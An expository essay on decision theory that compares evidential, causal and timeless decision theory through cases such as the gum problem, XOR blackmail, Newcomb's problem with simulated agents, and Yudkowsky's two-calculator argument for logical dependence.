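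Whether the tickle defence also removes the correlation with a predictor or twin depends on what that party tracks. The gene affects the choice only through the craving, so an agent who knows her craving learns nothing more about the gene from her choice. But if a predictor is right 99% of the time even among people with the same cravings and inclinations, as in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, her choice is still evidence about the prediction. It is also still evidence about what a twin will choose if the twin carries the same reasoning through to its end. EDT therefore needs no special rule for using the tickle defence in one problem and not in the other, although Yudkowsky complains that nobody has formalised one. It only has to condition on everything the agent knows about herself.

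### When everyone who knows about the gene chews gum

The gum problem has a deeper fault, which Yudkowsky acknowledges both alone and with Soares. In a population made up entirely of CDT agents, or of EDT agents who use the tickle defence, everyone who reads the published figures about the gene starts to chew gum, whether or not they carry it. Chewing is then no evidence of the gene among informed people. Yudkowsky can restore the correlation only by inventing a world in which carriers and non-carriers follow different decision theories.

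Yudkowsky and Soares find the same fault in the smoking version. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. For the correlation to hold, the agent would have to live among people who decide differently from her and be unaware of both this and her own desires. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to stop using it, although their own theory handles it well.

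In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Newcomb's Soda, participants in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One soda produces an entirely subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other produces one for vanilla. Everyone who drank the soda that produces the desire for chocolate will later receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Among earlier participants, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

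| | Value of chocolate | Value of vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing with the ice cream in front of her | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Binding herself before she drinks the soda | $500,000 | $501,000 |

An EDT agent would commit to vanilla in advance if she could, but otherwise she eats chocolate. EDT, like CDT, can therefore lead an agent to restrict her own later choices. When Yudkowsky tried both puzzles on four friends, three took one box in Newcomb's problem, and all four chose vanilla.

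An evidentialist can question whether the 90% figure applies to her. It comes from people who presumably ate the flavour they wanted, and an agent who chooses a flavour by calculating expected utility has little reason to think that a preference she cannot feel is influencing her choice. The case is an objection to her view only if the soda somehow affects the calculation itself.

### The cosmic ray problem

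Yudkowsky and Soares give two more cases that they think nobody can answer by appealing to self-knowledge. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. If she then took the $100, the most likely explanation would be a cosmic ray, so she values taking the $100 at $100 − $1,000 = −$900 and takes the $1. Her belief about herself is correct, because she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her.

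The case depends on how certain she is that she would not choose the $100 without a ray. Let r be the probability of a ray, and s the probability that she would choose the $100 if no ray interfered. When both are small, the probability that a ray has struck, given that she takes the $100, is about r/(r + s). The larger note is worth $99 more, so she gives it up only if that probability exceeds roughly 9.9%, which requires s to be less than about nine times r. If rays strike one agent in a million, she gives up the $100 only if she thinks her chance of choosing it without a ray is below about nine in a million.

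An evidentialist can fairly say that no sensible person starts out with such a belief, and that an EDT agent with any real doubt about her choice takes the $100. This answers the practical worry better than the theoretical one. An agent who expects to take the $100 takes it, and an agent who is sure she will take the $1 takes that, so both predict their own choices correctly. EDT gives the second agent no reason to think she has made a mistake. CDT and FDT agents would take the $100 whatever anyone told them about their habits.

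Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had used a similar example and attributed the problem to conditioning itself. The probability of an outcome given an act depends on what might have led to the act, such as a cosmic ray, but a person deciding whether to do something wants to know what would happen if they did it.

### XOR blackmail

In the other case, which requires no strange belief about oneself, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who is never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not. (Logicians call "exactly one of the two" XOR.) The letter explains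 all this.

| | House has termites | House is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

An EDT agent who receives the letter reasons that if she pays, her house must have no termites, and if she refuses, it must have them. She would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so she pays. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If t is the probability of termites, agents who would refuse lose t × $1,000,000 on average, and agents who would pay lose an additional (1 − t) × $1,000.

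Soares and Fallenstein's original version has larger sums. A program that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can predict the program demands $100 million on the same terms. On average, the program loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million if it is disposed to pay, and $0.6 million if it is disposed to refuse.

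The tickle defence does not help here. In the gum problem, a common cause links the act and the gene, and the agent can look for traces of it in herself. In XOR blackmail, the link comes from the letter, whose arrival depends on both the termites and what she would do. The link remains even if she knows her own motives perfectly and knows that she is going to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think she can avoid paying only if she is so certain of refusing that she gives paying a probability of zero and cannot condition on it. They cite Joyce's objection that EDT cannot be the correct theory if it works only once somebody else has identified the best act and convinced the agent that she will choose it.

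Some evidentialists might accept the result because, among people who receive such a letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. But this compares people whose houses were sound all along with people whose houses were not. Had a payer been disposed to refuse, she would have had the same sound house and no letter. *EDT and the Ostrich* uses another new case against the same defence of EDT. It agrees with Lewis that EDT recommends "managing the news", but does not accept his evidence, which is that EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem. FDT also takes one box, and nobody accuses it of managing the news.

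A better reply is to choose a plan before the letter arrives. At that point a plan to refuse is no evidence of termites, so an EDT agent compares the average losses and prefers to refuse. She would even pay up to (1 − t) × $1,000 to keep the letter from reaching her. Oesterheld favours building this attitude, which he calls "updatelessness", into the way an agent decides, so that she follows the plan that looked best in advance even if she never made one. This solves XOR blackmail, but an agent who refuses with the letter in her hand is choosing what she knows to be the worse news, so she no longer follows the rule that Ahmed defends.

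### Conditioning on a computation's output and intervening on it

An evidentialist can also change what she conditions on. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai, who went on to develop updateless decision theory, imagined a program that knows its own source code S and must choose an output for a given input. When Yudkowsky summarised TDT soon after in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai remarked that Yudkowsky's theory seemed to be "causal", while his own could be called an "evidential" TDT. Dai's program evaluates a strategy by provisionally assuming that S is logically equivalent to it, then working out what else would probably be true. He thought this was simpler and asked what advantage the causal approach had.

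If C is the output of the computation that the agent is running, the two versions are:

Evidential: EU(a) = Σ P(o | C = a) · U(o)

Causal: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(C = a)) · U(o)

(Yudkowsky's 2010 paper blurs the contrast by describing TDT in words as calculating utility "conditional upon" the output, although it also classes TDT as a causal theory.)

The versions agree in the twin dilemma because C determines what both twins do. Both versions also lead the agent to chew gum. In Yudkowsky's diagram, the gene affects *which* computation a person runs but not what any particular computation outputs. The agent therefore learns nothing about her genes by finding out that a certain computation outputs "chew", although she might by finding out that she herself has chewed.

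The evidential and causal versions can disagree when C is evidence about something that it does not determine. Suppose an agent must decide whether to throw away $1,000. She will receive $1,000,000 if an unproved mathematical conjecture is true, whatever she does, and she thinks this 50% likely. Her reasoning draws on related mathematics, and she thinks it 90% likely to end in "throw it away" if the conjecture is true and 10% likely if it is false. If she conditions on C, she values throwing the money away at $899,000 and keeping it at $100,000. If she instead intervenes on C, she cuts its link to the conjecture, and the values become $499,000 and $500,000. The evidential version runs into the gum problem again, this time with a mathematical fact, and the causal version avoids it. A tickle defence may be available here too, since an agent who knows that she follows the evidential formula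 can foresee its answer whether or not the conjecture is true.

XOR blackmail separates the two versions only once the agent has taken the letter into account. Before the letter comes, C and the termites are independent, so both versions refuse. Afterward, C = "pay" implies a sound house, so the evidential version pays. A causal agent who uses the letter to estimate the chance of termites, then holds that estimate fixed while she varies C, still refuses. In the 2009 discussion, one reply to Dai suggested that the difference between the two approaches might disappear for an agent who does not update on what she observes.

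Both versions need mathematics that has not been fully developed. The evidential version needs probabilities conditional on C having an output other than its actual one, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has properly defined probabilities conditional on a false statement of logic. This is partly why they chose intervention for FDT, but intervention requires a diagram of everything that depends on C, and they have no general method for drawing one.

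## Two calculators: why uncertainty about a computation links distant events

TDT starts from an argument about belief. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who wants accurate probabilities for certain distant events must include the output of a computation as a separate node in her causal diagram, alongside the physical causes. He adds that people who accept this may still disagree about how to choose. TDT needs the argument because the theory tells an agent to choose as if she were setting that output.

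### Dice in sealed envelopes

Ordinary causal diagrams can explain many correlations between distant events. Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the number on two slips of paper, and sends one slip to Outer Mongolia and the other to Neptune, each in a sealed envelope. At each place, a helper rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. The helpers act so close together in time that no signal could pass between them, even at the speed of light.

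A diagram that shows only the helpers' dice and their sums has two unconnected halves, which wrongly implies that the sums are independent. A sum of 10 in Mongolia means that the envelope holds at least a 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. Pearl's method depends on the *Markov condition*, which requires the background factors that a diagram leaves out to be independent of one another. This diagram violates the condition because the same missing number affects both sums. Adding a node for the number in the envelope, with an arrow to each sum, repairs the diagram, and that number then screens off one sum from the other.

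A correlation that remains after we account for every cause in a diagram is therefore a sign that the diagram is incomplete. If two coins far apart landed the same way a thousand times in a row, anyone would conclude that something explained the match.

### The same sum in Mongolia and on Neptune

Yudkowsky then replaces the dice with two calculators, which will both multiply 678 by 987 and show the result at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. Before then, an observer checks both machines transistor by transistor and concludes that they will work. She does not do the multiplication, but a trustworthy source tells her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She thinks the two are equally likely.

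The observer now knows the complete physical state of both machines. With dice and envelopes, that much knowledge would leave no correlation between the two places. With calculators it leaves a perfect one:

| | Neptune shows 669,186 | Neptune shows 669,168 |
|---|---|---|
| Mongolia shows 669,186 | 50% | 0% |
| Mongolia shows 669,168 | 0% | 50% |

The bets she would accept show that she does not think the displays are independent, which would put 25% in every cell. She might pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, or $1 for one that pays $10 if Neptune shows 669,168, since each is worth $5 to her. But she would not pay even 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if *both* happen, although independence would make it worth $25. She would also pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if *at least one* happens, because one of them must. If she assumed independence, she would put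 the chance at 75%, value the ticket at about $1.58, and turn down a certain profit.

The factory that made both machines is a common cause, but it can't account for what remains. It explains why the machines are alike, and she has already seen for herself that they are. So Yudkowsky adds a *latent* node, meaning one that nobody observes directly, for the output of the computation:

factory → Mongolian machine → Mongolian display

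factory → Neptunian machine → Neptunian display

output of 678 × 987 → Mongolian display

output of 678 × 987 → Neptunian display

If x stands for the possible outputs, the probability of any pair of displays, given the two machines, is now

P(Mongolian display, Neptunian display | machines) = Σ P(x) · P(Mongolian display | its machine, x) · P(Neptunian display | its machine, x)

This gives a probability of 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 50% that both calculators display 669,186, and a probability of 0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0 for a mismatch.

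The observer can learn the value of the new node only through some physical process that she trusts to match it, such as a third calculator, a pencil and paper, or her own brain. If she sees the display of the calculator in Mongolia, she knows at once what the one on Neptune shows, but nothing has travelled between them. Similarly, someone who posts one of a pair of socks to a distant star and then notices that the other is black learns the colour of the first without affecting it.

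Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic separately. The displays would still agree, so the machines do not need a shared history. Two events are *logically dependent*, or "subjunctively dependent" in their paper, when both follow from the output of one computation. A coincidence does not create this relation. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the buyer in Paris chosen green.

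### What the extra node stands for

Some statisticians would object that 678 × 987 is a fixed number, which either equals 669,186 or does not, so it makes no sense to give it a probability of 50%. Yudkowsky replies that a die roll inside a sealed envelope is just as fixed. A probability measures somebody's ignorance, and people need such a measure in order to act. He imagines a choice between two gambles. In one, you die if the product is 669,186. In the other, you die unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person with no time to multiply takes the first gamble, since the second kills her 15 times in 16. (The product is in fact 669,186, so she would die, but she would still have chosen well on what she knew.)

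The extra node represents a limitation of real agents: "we do not always have enough computing power to know what we believe". An agent who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would not need the node. Once she had inspected one machine, she would know what it was going to show, and news from Neptune would add nothing. Yudkowsky admitted in a 2010 discussion, *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, that this limitation is awkward to represent, because uncertainty about logic disappears if one analyses it for long enough, and Pearl's system makes no provision for it.

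The node also has to represent a specific computation, such as 678 times 987, rather than an algorithm such as "multiply", whose output depends on its inputs. If one calculator multiplies 678 by 987 and another multiplies 3 by 4, they run the same algorithm but display different results.

Yudkowsky claims that our *uncertainty* about a computation follows the same rules as our uncertainty about a common cause, including the rules for inference and screening off. He does not mean that the number 669,186 physically lights up a display, even though the diagram has an arrow from the product to the screen. Likewise, a diagram with a node labelled "calculator" makes good predictions even though calculators are not part of fundamental physics. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what sort of thing a computation is.

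This is a good answer for belief but a less complete one for choice, because it is not obvious that a node that merely records the agent's ignorance should be treated as something she sets. An evidentialist could accept everything about the calculators and conclude only that the displays are correlated, which is all that EDT needs in the twin dilemma. To justify intervening on the node, Yudkowsky must also show that the arrows from it describe what would change if the output were different.

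### Calculators that make mistakes

Real machines sometimes fail. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, three slightly unreliable calculators work out 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. Most people would conclude that the answer is probably 56,088, treating the displays as three pieces of evidence about one hidden fact. To put numbers on this, suppose that the two candidates were equally likely at first, and that each machine is right 99% of the time and otherwise shows the other candidate. The odds in favour of 56,088 are then

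(0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 99 to 1

The dissenting machine cancels one of the other two, so the observer is as confident as she would be after seeing a single display.

Yudkowsky later had doubts about this picture. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* discusses a similar set of three calculators, two showing 17 and one showing 18. He thought his brain was representing the true answer as a node with three error-prone descendants, but he was not sure this diagram was correct. A more principled one might represent uncertainty about *which* computation determines each display, so that a faulty calculator gives the right answer to some other question. The two diagrams can lead to the same beliefs about the displays, but they differ over whether a faulty calculator is still an instance of the original computation.

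### Andy, Bob and a world that cannot exist

Yudkowsky's second change to the standard diagram represents the agent's own decision as the output of a computation. He first argues that an accurate diagram must show causes for the decision. People routinely predict one another's decisions. They know, for example, that a passer-by is more likely to stoop for a $50 bill than for a $1 bill. Medical researchers toss coins to decide which patients receive a drug because facts about the patients would influence the researchers' own decisions. The tosses need only be unrelated to those facts, not random in any deeper sense. A sequence of tosses already used to divide the same patients in an earlier trial would be no use, however random it was.

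To give the decision more than one instance, Yudkowsky introduces Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer that can reproduce its workings exactly. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings. She runs the copy, sees which boxes it takes, and fills or empties box B accordingly. At 8 a.m. the original Andy chooses. The diagram has the same shape as the one for the calculators:

Andy at 7 a.m. → simulated Andy → box B

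Andy at 7 a.m. → Andy at 8 a.m.

output of Andy's computation → simulated Andy

output of Andy's computation → Andy at 8 a.m.

An observer who examined Andy completely at 7 a.m. would still expect both Andys to make the same choice, even if the observer could not work out what that choice would be. Neal agrees that a predictor could copy a program on a digital computer and perfectly predict what it would do. But he considers this a separate problem, because Newcomb's problem is about what human beings should do, and the right answer for a program might be different.

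Yudkowsky next imagines Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand of these games. When Bob sees a player take only box B, he correctly infers that it holds a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he reasons that the predictor has already run her simulation and left the box empty, so he would get nothing by taking it alone. He has stopped using the diagram that predicted the other thousand games, and Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case.

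Bob is also imagining a world in which the simulated Bob takes both boxes and the real Bob takes one, although both carry out the same computation. Yudkowsky compares this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Before anyone had proved the theorem, mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false, because they did not yet know that this was impossible. Bob, however, already knows that one computation cannot have two outputs. Yudkowsky calls what Bob imagines a "definitely impossible possible world" and proposes that nobody should evaluate an act by imagining one. An agent who follows this rule compares a world where both Bobs take one box with a world where both take two. One of these is also impossible, but she can't tell which until she has finished deciding.

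He makes the same criticism of someone who avoids gum because abstainers seldom carry the gene. Suppose all carriers run the same computation, which outputs "chew". A carrier who thinks "if I abstained, I would probably not have the gene" is imagining that this computation outputs "abstain" in her and "chew" in every other carrier. If it really output "abstain", every carrier would abstain and the correlation would disappear.

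Yudkowsky and Soares find this mistake both in the Damascus case and in the reasoning of a CDT agent who gets $1,000 from a game with a perfect predictor. She says she would have left with nothing if she had taken one box, as if the predictor would then have been wrong for the only time.

### How a causal theorist can reply

A causal theorist can deny that Bob imagines any contradiction. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) starts from Lewis's standard account of "what would have happened if". On that account, if the world is deterministic, the nearest world in which Bob acts differently matches the actual one until just before his act, when a small miracle changes what he does. The simulation runs as before, but the real Bob departs from it. A calculator that misfires after a cosmic ray hits it likewise breaks no law of arithmetic. Yudkowsky's argument requires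 both instances to work properly, and on Lewis's account the real Bob does not.

The reply removes the contradiction, but Bob then evaluates one-boxing as though a malfunction had produced it. He wants to know which conclusion his reasoning should reach, and he has no reason to expect a malfunction.

Lewis's account also creates a problem, which Ahmed pointed out. Suppose a scientist is almost certain that a set of deterministic laws is true. She must either endorse or deny them in a paper, and she cares only about being right. Suppose also that the laws are true and she is going to endorse them. If she had denied them, a small miracle would have occurred, so the laws would have been false and her denial correct. CDT then permits her to deny laws she firmly believes.

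One remedy Williamson and Sandgren offer is to let causal theorists use impossible worlds, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. In the nearest such world, the past and the laws stay exactly the same, yet the scientist acts differently. Her denial is then mistaken, so under CDT she should endorse the laws. Williamson and Sandgren keep the impossibility small and local, so that the world is otherwise as close as it can be to a possible one.

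If Bob adopts this remedy, he can openly accept the kind of world that Yudkowsky wants to rule out. Bob can't influence the simulation because it is in the past, so he holds it fixed while he varies his act. Yudkowsky and Soares can't easily call this absurd in itself, since they describe an agent's hypothetical scenarios as tools, like notes on scratch paper, rather than beliefs. A scenario can be impossible and still help an agent choose well. The calculator example shows that Bob must *believe* the two choices will match. To show that he should also preserve the match when he compares his options, a critic needs cases in which ignoring it leads to bad choices, such as the agent who will not pay a dollar for a coin that could save her from Death.

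In Neal's answer, an agent who may be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, so no shared node is needed. Neal treats the real and simulated participants as two choosers, whose separate gains of $499,500 add up to $999,000, the difference between both taking one box and both taking two. But his answer requires the simulation to be conscious, while the shared-node approach does not.

### Prediction without simulation

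A predictor may not need to run a simulation. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose schoolteacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5,050, because the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101. One multiplication gives the same result as 99 additions. Similarly, a predictor might leave out the parts of Andy's thinking that don't affect his choice. If she can prove that her shortcut always gives Andy's answer, a mismatch would be a contradiction, so one node can stand for the output of both computations.

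The predictor usually has no proof of what Andy will choose. Suppose the real Andy will choose in a room with green walls, and she simulates him a million times in rooms of every other colour. If 999 in every 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, she can be about 99.9% confident that he will too. Andy must not know that green marks the real room, since he might then reason differently there. His choice also has to be stable. If tiny disturbances changed his mind, the simulations might split 70 to 30, and she could then be no more than about 70% confident in her prediction.

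Yudkowsky thinks people are more stable than Neal does. He believes they have strong opinions about Newcomb's problem, and that small disturbances do not produce those opinions. He jokes that a philosopher who argued that his own choice was unpredictable would probably be opinionated enough to predict easily. If he heard that someone could predict a person's choice with 90% accuracy after an hour's conversation, he says, he would be sceptical but open to persuasion. Neither offers measurements that would settle the matter for careful reasoners.

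Some mathematical methods are fast and almost always right. The Rabin–Miller test checks whether a number is prime by trying it against randomly chosen "bases". A number that is not prime passes for at most a quarter of them, so its chance of passing ten independent trials is at most 1 in 4¹⁰, or less than one in a million. The test's result is therefore strongly correlated with whether the number is prime, even though the two are different computations.

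Yudkowsky represents a predictor of this kind by drawing an arrow from the output of Andy's computation to the prediction and giving it a probability, such as 99.9%. The arrow points that way because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, but changing the prediction would not change Andy. By the same test, he does not need an arrow for Neal's predictor, who uses church membership lists, because the lists would be the same if Andy reasoned differently today. The test is inconclusive for someone who predicts Andy after an hour's conversation, because her forecast might depend on his reasoning or only on his manner.

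Yudkowsky calls this treatment "somewhat ad-hoc". He thinks the underlying problem is that Bayesian networks, which include Pearl's diagrams, are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose that A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, each with some probability. Someone who knows that A has happened can still learn more about D by finding out whether B has. But if A logically *implies* B, B implies C and C implies D, then A alone proves D, and learning B adds no further information. A person who knows A but has not yet followed the proof may still be unsure of D, and the network cannot efficiently represent her uncertainty. Yudkowsky says that if his arrow ever leads an agent to imagine a world that she can tell is inconsistent, the arrow will have to be removed.

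He had listed related gaps in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He had no complete method for drawing diagrams in which some computations depend on others, are only loosely correlated with them, or reason about them without simulating them exactly. He thought CDT did no better, since its defenders generally take the corresponding probabilities as given. Philosophical puzzles obscure this difficulty for both theories because they specify what depends on what.

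## How timeless decision theory chooses

Given a diagram of the problem, timeless decision theory (TDT) needs only a rule for using it to choose. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says that an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she is running, including everywhere else it is run or simulated. She treats her choice as settling that output, which in turn determines what the other instances do.

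### The formula

If C is the output of the agent's computation, TDT's formula differs from CDT's in one respect. The agent intervenes on C instead of on her physical act:

TDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(C = a)) · U(o)

Yudkowsky's own version, from August 2009, amounts to this:

argmax over a of Σ U(o) · P(this computation yields a □→ o | rest of universe)

"Argmax" returns the act with the highest total, not the total itself. Σ, U(o) and the upright bar mean what they did in the earlier formulas. The boxed arrow is the philosophers' sign for "if this were so, that would be so". Yudkowsky defines it as one of Pearl's interventions, with the variable on the left set directly. "Rest of universe" stands for whatever else the agent knows. "This computation" is the evaluation of the formula itself, so the formula refers to its own result.

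A program can refer to all of itself without containing an endless series of copies within copies. Logicians have a standard technique for this, which Yudkowsky calls a "Gödelian diagonal" after Kurt Gödel. An example in English is the instruction: Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction.

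Evaluating the formula could still lead to an endless regress. To work out the result of taking one box, the agent has to predict what a simulation of her does, but the simulation is evaluating the same formula, so it has to predict her. The intervention breaks this loop. For each option, she sets C to a trial value instead of calculating it, cuts C off from the reasoning that normally produces it, and gives the simulation the same value. If she has two options, she makes two finite calculations and compares the results. Yudkowsky says this is why the loop of "I simulate you simulating me" ends quickly in the simple cases he knew how to analyse.

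### Why the agent must not explain her own choice

The intervention also prevents a subtler mistake, which the computer scientist Gary Drescher pointed out. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) discusses it in detail. Suppose an agent can choose among several numbered acts, each worth its own number. She works out that act 7 is worth 7. Then she considers act 6 and thinks, "I always choose the best act, so if I chose act 6, it would have to be worth at least 7." Each step is sound, but the conclusion contradicts the fact that act 6 is worth 6.

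She would be right to reason like this about a choice she had already made. If she chose act 6, forgot, and heard from a reliable friend what she had done, she should infer that she had thought it best. Yudkowsky compares this with a familiar example about President Kennedy's assassination. If we learn that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, we conclude somebody else did. But if Oswald *had not* shot him, then on the standard account nobody would have. An agent weighing her options needs the second kind of "if". Once she has cut C off from its causes, she can no longer infer anything from "I choose act 6" about why she chose it.

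Wei Dai thought his own approach avoided the mistake without causal diagrams. His program would replace itself with the instruction "return act 6" in a model of the world, run the model, and check the result. Yudkowsky agreed that this might work for an agent that could simulate everything outside itself exactly. But a real agent is part of the world, and even its computer's transistors exert a slight gravitational pull on everything else. The agent can't complete the model without already knowing what it is going to compute, so he thought it would need something like a causal diagram.

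### From the diagram to an act

The procedure begins with a diagram that has no loops and represents the outputs of computations as well as physical events. Yudkowsky uses elimination to decide whether a distant event depends on the agent's computation, C. In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns that her act is correlated with the contents of box B, that neither influences the other, and that the correlation persists after she inspects her own source code. That inspection would have revealed any physical common cause. She still doesn't know what the code will output, and because that is her only remaining uncertainty, the output must be what links the two. Yudkowsky offers this argument to anyone who suspects he built his preferred answer into the diagram, and he invites critics to find another diagram that fits the same facts.

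The argument is strong for a program that can read its own code, but people cannot inspect themselves that thoroughly. If a person's choice is still correlated with a prediction after she has examined her motives, she may have overlooked some ordinary cause, as in Neal's town of Norwegians and Italians. Yudkowsky also has no general method for inventing the diagram, a step he called "still magic" in a reply to Dai.

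Next, the agent takes into account what she knows about the starting state of her computation, including her own desires. If her utility function gives a positive value to smoking (Eells's "tickle"), she already has whatever evidence that provides about a lesion, and nothing she decides afterwards adds to it. Yudkowsky connects this step with free will. Education and upbringing help to determine *which* person makes a decision, but the decision is still up to that person.

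He thinks CDT can go wrong here even when it recommends the right act. As he describes it, a CDT agent with a taste for cigarettes rightly decides to smoke, but she underestimates her risk of cancer because she calculates it as if she were no more likely than anyone else to have the lesion. A more careful CDT agent could avoid this error by conditioning on her own desires before she intervenes on her act.

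A TDT agent then sets C to each of her options in turn. Each time, she leaves whatever influenced her computation unchanged and recalculates everything that depends on its output. This includes consequences she already knows about, which is why, in a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker, she pays the driver who has rescued her. Her computation then outputs the option with the highest expected utility.

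### Andy takes one box

Andy, whose mind runs on a computer, chooses at 8 a.m., an hour after the predictor has copied him. He knows the state from which both he and the copy started, but not yet what his computation will output, so he tries each possibility:

| | C = take one box | C = take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The copy, soon after 7 a.m. | takes one box | takes both boxes |
| Box B | full | empty |
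| Andy, at 8 a.m. | takes one box | takes both boxes |
| Andy receives | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Andy takes one box. If the predictor's method matches his output only 99% of the time, he replaces the certainties in the table with probabilities of 99% and 1%. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, the same figures an EDT agent calculates.

If someone told Andy at 6 a.m. what was going to happen, he would do the same calculation and reach the same answer. Yudkowsky says the theory is "timeless" because it should give an agent the same advice at different times. Andy therefore gains nothing by committing himself to a choice before the predictor copies him, whereas a CDT agent would be eager to do so.

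### The twins cooperate

In the twin dilemma, C determines what both players do. If C is "cooperate", both cooperate and each receives $1,000,000. If C is "defect", both defect and each receives $1,000. The agent does not need to consider the $1,001,000 for a lone defector or the $0 for a lone cooperator, because those payoffs require one computation to have two outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same reasoning for an agent who follows functional decision theory. She asks what the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude, and her answer is "cooperate".

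The twins need not be certain that they run the same computation. Suppose that the other player runs it with probability s. Otherwise, some unrelated process makes the other player cooperate with probability c, whatever the agent does. The values are then:

Cooperate: [s + (1 − s) × c] × $1,000,000

Defect: (1 − s) × c × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Cooperating is worth s × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than defecting, so the agent should cooperate if s is greater than one in a thousand. A general resemblance between the players does not count towards s. If both players like the word "cooperate" because they had the same schoolteacher, an EDT agent may treat her own choice as evidence about the other player's. A TDT agent takes the teacher's influence as given and considers only whether C affects the other player.

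Drescher had reached a similar conclusion without a formal theory. In his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he set up a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $100 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Each player can find the correct choice and knows that the other can too. The correct choice must be the same for both, so each can predict what the other will do, just as a person who adds two numbers properly knows what another competent person will get. With these payoffs, s would have to exceed 1/99, or about 1%, for cooperation to be the better choice.

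Drescher hesitated to say that he *was* the computation he shared with Yudkowsky. In a game between them, he wanted points for himself and did not care how many Yudkowsky got, whereas the shared computation could not favour either of them. He preferred to say that he was one of the physical people carrying it out, and that if he chose to cooperate, Yudkowsky would too. Drescher thought this was only a different way of expressing TDT. His wording makes it clearer how two selfish people can use the theory, since each puts his own payoff into the formula and they need to share only the reasoning that leads from payoffs to acts.

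### Louie chews gum

Louie faces the gum problem without knowing whether he has the gene or which decision algorithm he is running. In Yudkowsky's diagram, the gene influences which algorithm a person has, and the algorithm's output determines whether that person chews, but no arrow leads from the gene to the output. Similarly, if a coin toss decides whether a factory builds a machine that calculates 678 × 987 or one that calculates 3 × 4, the toss determines what the machine will display but doesn't affect what 3 × 4 equals.

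An EDT agent who imagines that he chews infers that he probably has the kind of algorithm that carriers have, and so probably has the gene. Louie imagines instead that his computation outputs "chew". This affects whether he chews, but it tells him nothing about which algorithm the gene gave him, because he has set the output by hand. If g is his probability of carrying the gene, his risks are:

Chew: g × 89% + (1 − g) × 8%

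Abstain: g × 99% + (1 − g) × 11%

Chewing lowers his risk by 3 + 7g percentage points. The difference is positive for every possible g, so Louie chews.

It is not entirely clear that Louie can apply the formula, since he doesn't know which computation "this computation" refers to. Yudkowsky remarked in 2009 that an agent who cannot observe his own utility function has gone beyond the theory as he had formulated it. In this problem, though, Louie can settle on chewing without knowing which algorithm he runs. Suppose that all carriers run one algorithm and everybody else runs another. "Chew" is the better output for both, because it reduces the risk from 99% to 89% for carriers and from 11% to 8% for everybody else. If gum helped carriers but harmed everyone else, Louie's uncertainty about himself would matter, and he would need a good estimate of g.

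A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 post objected that everybody might want to smoke and the gene might only make the desire stronger, so a person couldn't tell from her desires whether she has the gene. This is a fair objection to the idea that an agent can always learn about her genes from her desires. But it doesn't change what TDT recommends, because the agent's probability of having the gene stays the same whichever output she imagines.

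TDT thus separates the gene from the predictor, as Yudkowsky wanted. The three theories differ in what an agent allows to vary when she imagines choosing differently:

| | EDT | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of her decision, such as a gene | Vary, unless she knows something that screens them off | Fixed | Fixed |
| Other instances of her computation, such as a predictor's simulation | Vary | Fixed | Vary |
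| Effects of her act | Vary | Vary | Vary |

### Impossible worlds and untestable predictions

Yudkowsky concedes that a TDT agent imagines impossible worlds, as the causal theorist Bob does. If Andy is going to take one box, the right-hand column of his table describes something that could not have happened. Unlike Bob, Andy does not know this while he compares the columns.

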